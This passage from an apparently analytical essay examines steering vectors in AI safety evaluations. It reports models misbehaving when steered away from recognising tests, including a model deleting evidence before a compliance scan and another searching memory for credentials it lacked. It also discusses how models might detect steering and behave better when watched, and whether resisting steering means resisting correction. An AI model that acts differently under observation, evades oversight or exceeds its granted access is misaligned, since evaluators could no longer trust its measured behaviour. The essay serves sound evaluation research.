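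Most of the measured drift therefore occurs because the pattern of earlier actions outweighs the instruction, which is still present. This is not self-directed adjustment. GPT-5 mini comes closer when it plans to break a rule for the sake of something else, but the drift was strongest when someone had placed arguments in the code. None of these experiments shows an agent setting itself a new goal without outside pressure or a transcript to copy.

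### Experiments that would decide

One test would apply Kenton and colleagues' definition directly by changing what a restart does. The software could double the steering strength every time Llama writes "Wait" and return it to its original level if the model carries on with a short, plain answer. The model could learn this from its failed attempts over several questions in one conversation, or the experimenter could explain it. Llama should then restart less and write more plainly if it is pursuing an answer, but keep restarting if it is reproducing a familiar pattern.

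A simpler version would block the model's usual way of recovering by setting the probability of restart phrases to zero while the steering continues. If the answers still returned to the topic as often by other means, that would suggest the adjustment is aimed at returning to the topic more than at producing the phrase. If recoveries became less common, that would suggest they depend on the phrase, though the model could still have a goal that it has only one way to reach.

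In both tests the goal appears in the prompt, so on-topic text can always help the model return to it. Neither Arike and colleagues nor Everitt and colleagues tested goals that a model acquires in training. An experimenter could test such a goal under steering by training a model to favour trains over planes when it gives travel advice, and never mentioning this preference in the conversation. She would then steer the model toward aviation while users asked how to get from one city to another. For comparison, she would use a copy without the travel training, steered so that its first sentences favoured planes equally often. If only the trained model came back to trains, and did so with different arguments for different journeys, the return would be due to the trained preference rather than the prompt. The nearest existing evidence is Claude Opus 4.5's resistance to prefills, which, unlike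 a steering vector, are not reapplied as the model generates text. McKenzie and colleagues list a related open problem, whether models resist steering that bears on harm, honesty or the recognition of a test.

The most direct experiment would change the goal inside the model. Researchers would find where Llama represents the request during the off-topic passage, as Arghal and colleagues did for the goal square in a maze. They would then replace "probability" with "compound interest" there, without changing the text, and see which subject the model turns to after "Wait, I made a mistake!" If it explained compound interest, that representation would be determining the subject. If it still explained probability, the text could be determining the subject, or the researchers could have changed the wrong representation.

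## What this means for evaluations and safeguards that use steering

Safety evaluations are less informative if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Current models often recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that the situation looked like a test in more than 80% of its responses to a set of 100 scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave. To find out how a model would behave if it didn't recognise the test, developers steer it away from the idea of being tested and run the scenarios again. This only works if the model doesn't infer from the steering that it is being tested.

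### Steering away from "this is a test"

The evaluator builds a vector for evaluation awareness by contrasting prompts that describe a test with prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtracts it. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025). They first trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering then made it write code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was being evaluated. They had computed the vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the trained habit. But type hints are harmless, and a model may respond differently to a test of whether it will commit fraud.

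*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar model, which adds a marker to its output more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Steering vectors changed the marker's frequency less than a sentence in the system prompt did. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. But the model can read such a sentence and may not believe it.

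Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, has the most detailed results from a commercial model. Anthropic steered against 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" paired with "The following is a real scenario".

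Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made it mention testing much less often, and steering against some of them also made it misbehave in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random SAE latents reduced these mentions less and never led to misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

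In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has shared company secrets and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, it refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic steered it away from "undergoing testing" and toward "having a conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that the model had recognised the test without mentioning it. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual for Claude in these scenarios, and Anthropic says the steering may instead have impaired its reasoning.

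The random controls are evidence against general damage as the explanation, but they don't match all 14 vectors equally well. Anthropic gave the random latents the same length as the ten chosen latents. The four sentence-pair vectors had their own lengths, and steering with one of those four vectors produced the file deletion.

The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases, while in scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests but also reflects real improvement.

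### Later models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some training data, including scenarios that resembled its own tests, because it suspected that this data increased evaluation awareness. It then repeated the steering experiments on Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, on Opus 4.6. The table summarises the main results for the three models. An automated audit is a set of conversations in which another AI model probes for bad behaviour.

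| Model and test | Steering against evaluation awareness | Control vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, 100 scenarios | Misbehaviour rises from 0% to at most 8–9% | No misbehaviour |
| Opus 4.5, automated audits | Misbehaviour rises modestly | Similar but weaker rise |
| Opus 4.6, automated audits | One vector causes a moderate rise | Much smaller effects |

The Opus 4.5 result is the hardest to interpret. Random latents also increased misbehaviour, so some of the increase probably comes from simply disturbing the model. On tests of sycophancy and user deception, random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen ones, and some chosen vectors improved the model's behaviour.

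For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built its controls from sentence pairs too, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Steering with the vector that contrasts testing with conversation made the model more willing to assist with misuse and follow harmful system prompts. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may misbehave more in real use than in tests, or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it detects misuse. In the second case, the model would make the same check in real use, and steering removes a protection that users would normally face.

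Outside researchers have also used the method. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B against evaluation awareness hardly changed its measured self-preservation bias, while steering toward awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. But only 0.8% of the unsteered answers contained words associated with evaluation, so the model may have had little awareness to suppress.

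In all of these studies, a steered model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that steering toward the evaluation side makes three open-weight models talk about testing more, by an amount that varies between models. This confirms that the direction affects what models say, but not that it affects what they recognise. The problem is becoming more pressing, because Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. So far, the company has found only modest effects on that model's behaviour.

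Anthropic's accounts of the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 don't describe any case of a model remarking on the steering. They also don't include a count of such remarks, so a few could have gone unnoticed. If a model had written that something was interfering with its thoughts, a grader looking for mentions of testing might have missed it or counted it as evaluation awareness.

### The worry in four premises

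Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that steered evaluations may be reliable only for a limited time, because a model that detects the steering could change its behaviour strategically. Their warning depends on four premises:

1. Models can detect this kind of steering.
2. They do so without being asked.
3. Detecting it changes their behaviour.
4. The change serves the model's own aims.

The first premise is well supported for steering in general but not for these vectors. Models have detected injected concepts such as "bread", though how often varies widely by concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected an emergent-misalignment vector, which is closer to what a safety evaluator would use, and it hardly changed Qwen's answers about injection. Evaluators also use fairly weak steering. Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 at one layer, with a vector a quarter as long as a typical activation, because stronger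 steering produced strange output.

There is little evidence for the second premise. Nearly every detection experiment includes a question about injected thoughts. Even in the vaguest prompt, Lindsey asked the model whether anything was unusual, and hardly any answers suggested awareness of the concept. Llama-3.3-70B restarts its answers without being asked, but off-topic text alone can cause this. A model could also detect steering without mentioning it, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

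As for the third premise, the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering did not use this ability to resist it. An indirect route seems more plausible. A model that notices steering might infer that it is in a test, and the Claude results suggest that recognising a test can improve behaviour. But the model would have to make this inference while the vector suppresses the idea of a test. That could happen if the vector captures only part of the idea, but no published experiment seems to have checked whether it does.

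The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. None of the experiments on steering resistance or goal drift established that a model was protecting aims of its own. A model could also behave differently in tests without having hidden aims. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. A model may therefore be trying to meet the researchers' expectations rather than to deceive them.

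An evaluator can't ignore the worry just because the fourth premise is weak, since the first three would be enough to make her results wrong. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share $m$ of real cases, detects the steering in a share $d$ of trials, and always behaves well when it does. If detection is unrelated to the scenario, she will measure

$$m_{\text{measured}} = m(1 - d)$$

If $m$ is 10% and $d$ is 20%, roughly Opus 4.1's best rate when Lindsey asked it directly, the evaluator will measure 8%, which she couldn't tell from 10% with 100 scenarios. If $m$ is still 10% but $d$ is 95.5%, the rate of the best trained detector, she will measure less than 0.5% and may conclude that the model is safe. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the error is probably small for current models, but it would be large for a model that had learned to detect steering reliably and act on it.

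### Steering as a safeguard

Steering can also serve as a safeguard while a model is in use. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and less sycophantic. McKenzie and colleagues point out that steering resistance could protect a model against hostile steering but could also weaken these safeguards, because the model cannot distinguish hostile steering from beneficial steering.

The paper's own experiments suggest that both effects may be limited. A restart seems to depend on text that obviously doesn't belong in the answer. If someone asks for investment advice and a vector makes the model more honest about the risks, nothing in the answer is off topic, so there is no reason to expect a restart. A hostile vector that makes the advice subtly worse wouldn't trigger one either, for the same reason. Resistance depends on how visibly the steering disrupts the task and has little to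 do with whether the steering is good or bad. Even with vectors chosen to be disruptive, Llama-3.3-70B rarely restarted and improved its answer.

If resistance interfered with a safeguard, a developer might be able to reduce the resistance. McKenzie and colleagues used prompts to make restarts more common, and they suggest that prompts could also make restarts less common.

McKenzie and colleagues did not test safety-related vectors. Other researchers have since steered with such vectors, but they did not count restarts. The most surprising result comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. In one session, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, and it searched the computer's memory for credentials it lacked. Anthropic replayed the session while steering with an SAE latent for "unsafe and risky code".

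Steering against the latent made the model search less and do the task by ordinary means. Steering strongly toward it also reduced the search, because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering toward such a latent increased the bad behaviour, but stronger steering reduced it.

When a push toward unsafe behaviour ends in a refusal, it can look like resistance. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent seems to represent both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. At high strength, the second part has the stronger effect. This can happen without the model noticing the steering, so an evaluator who sees a steered model refuse can't conclude that it resisted.

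The same card shows that a steering safeguard chosen by its label can make a model less safe. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model think less before acting and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering toward "cautious" and "perfectionist".

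### Does resisting steering mean resisting correction?

If a model works against changes to its activations, it might also work against developers who try to correct it. Steering is one way to correct a model, so a model that undoes steering can undo a correction, whatever the reason. If the resistance came from a general tendency to return to an earlier goal, the same tendency could lead the model to ignore new instructions or act against retraining. The model also couldn't make an exception for its developers if it can't tell good steering from bad.

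The case against starts from the fact that Llama returns to the user's request, which is usually what a developer wants a model to do when something disrupts it. Developers also mostly correct models through instructions and retraining, rather than by continuously pushing on the activations. A new instruction changes what counts as being on task, and retraining changes the weights that produce the behaviour, so there is no outside push to resist. When Menon and colleagues edited the goal in the system prompt, most of the newer models adopted the new goal, at least when they could reason first.

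The second answer fits the present evidence better. Restarting an answer about probability is almost no evidence of how a model would respond to a developer who wanted to change its goals. An experimenter could test whether the two are related by steering Llama toward body positions while the system prompt states that the developer is doing this on purpose and wants the model to go along with it. If the restarts stopped, that would suggest the resistance yields to a legitimate instruction. If they continued as often as before, that would be some reason for concern, although a habit of correcting off-topic text could also explain it.

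### The cost of training for detection

A developer might want a model that reports hostile steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that this is possible, but with serious side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Its GSM8K maths score also fell, to 13.0%, though the Qwen models lost less.

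Applying only 70% of the trained change to Gemma brought MMLU back to 67.0% and GSM8K to 66.5%, but detection fell to 77%. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's other abilities, but this was not enough for Gemma.

The training also weakened refusals, raising Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering. Weak steering also had more effect after the training. At strength 4, the compliance vector raised the original model's compliance rate by one percentage point and the trained model's by 11. Fonseca Rivera and Africa note that even light fine-tuning on other material can erode refusals. Whatever the cause, a developer who released this model would have gained a way to detect one rare kind of attack but lost much of the protection against ordinary harmful requests.

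Such a model would also detect some of its developer's own steering, which would make steered evaluations harder to trust. As a compromise, the developer could train a separate copy and use it only for research on detection, but results from the copy might not apply to the released model.

### What an evaluator can check

An evaluator who uses steering to reduce a model's evaluation awareness should also run the same scenarios without steering and with random vectors. The random vectors should match each steering vector in length, be added at the same layers and tokens, and ideally have a similar effect on the model's next-word predictions. If they cause as much misbehaviour as the steering vector, the test shows that the model is fragile under steering, but not how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

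She can look for detection by asking the model about it after the scenario has ended. The question should come in a copy of the conversation with the steering switched off, so that it can't affect the behaviour under test. Three comparisons would help her interpret the answers:

- The same question after untouched runs gives the false-positive rate.
- The same question after runs with random vectors shows whether any disturbance produces a yes.
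- The steered transcript, given to the model as plain text without the steered cache, shows how much the model could infer from its own odd behaviour.

She could then compare how often the model misbehaves in runs where it reports steering and in runs where it doesn't. This takes many scenarios, because a small sample can mislead her. Suppose the model reports steering in 20 of 100 runs and misbehaves in 10% of runs whether or not it reports steering. She would see no misbehaviour in those 20 runs about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), and might wrongly conclude that detection had made the model behave well. With 1,000 scenarios and 200 reports, she would almost never see zero misbehaviour in the reported runs by chance.

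Internal readouts can reveal information missing from the model's output, but not whether the model acts on it. A probe for evaluation awareness, applied several layers after the steering, would show whether later layers have restored the representation of being tested, much as they repair other kinds of damage. The logit lens could show whether the answer "yes, I detect something" becomes more likely in intermediate layers even when the model finally answers no. Both methods need checking on steered runs where the evaluator knows the right answer, because steering can put a model into states that were absent from the probe's training data.

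Outsiders often can't run these checks on commercial models. The self-preservation study, for example, could not steer Claude Haiku 4.5. So readers of a system card depend on the developer to report the controls. A developer that already searches steered transcripts for mentions of testing could also count mentions of steering with almost no extra work.
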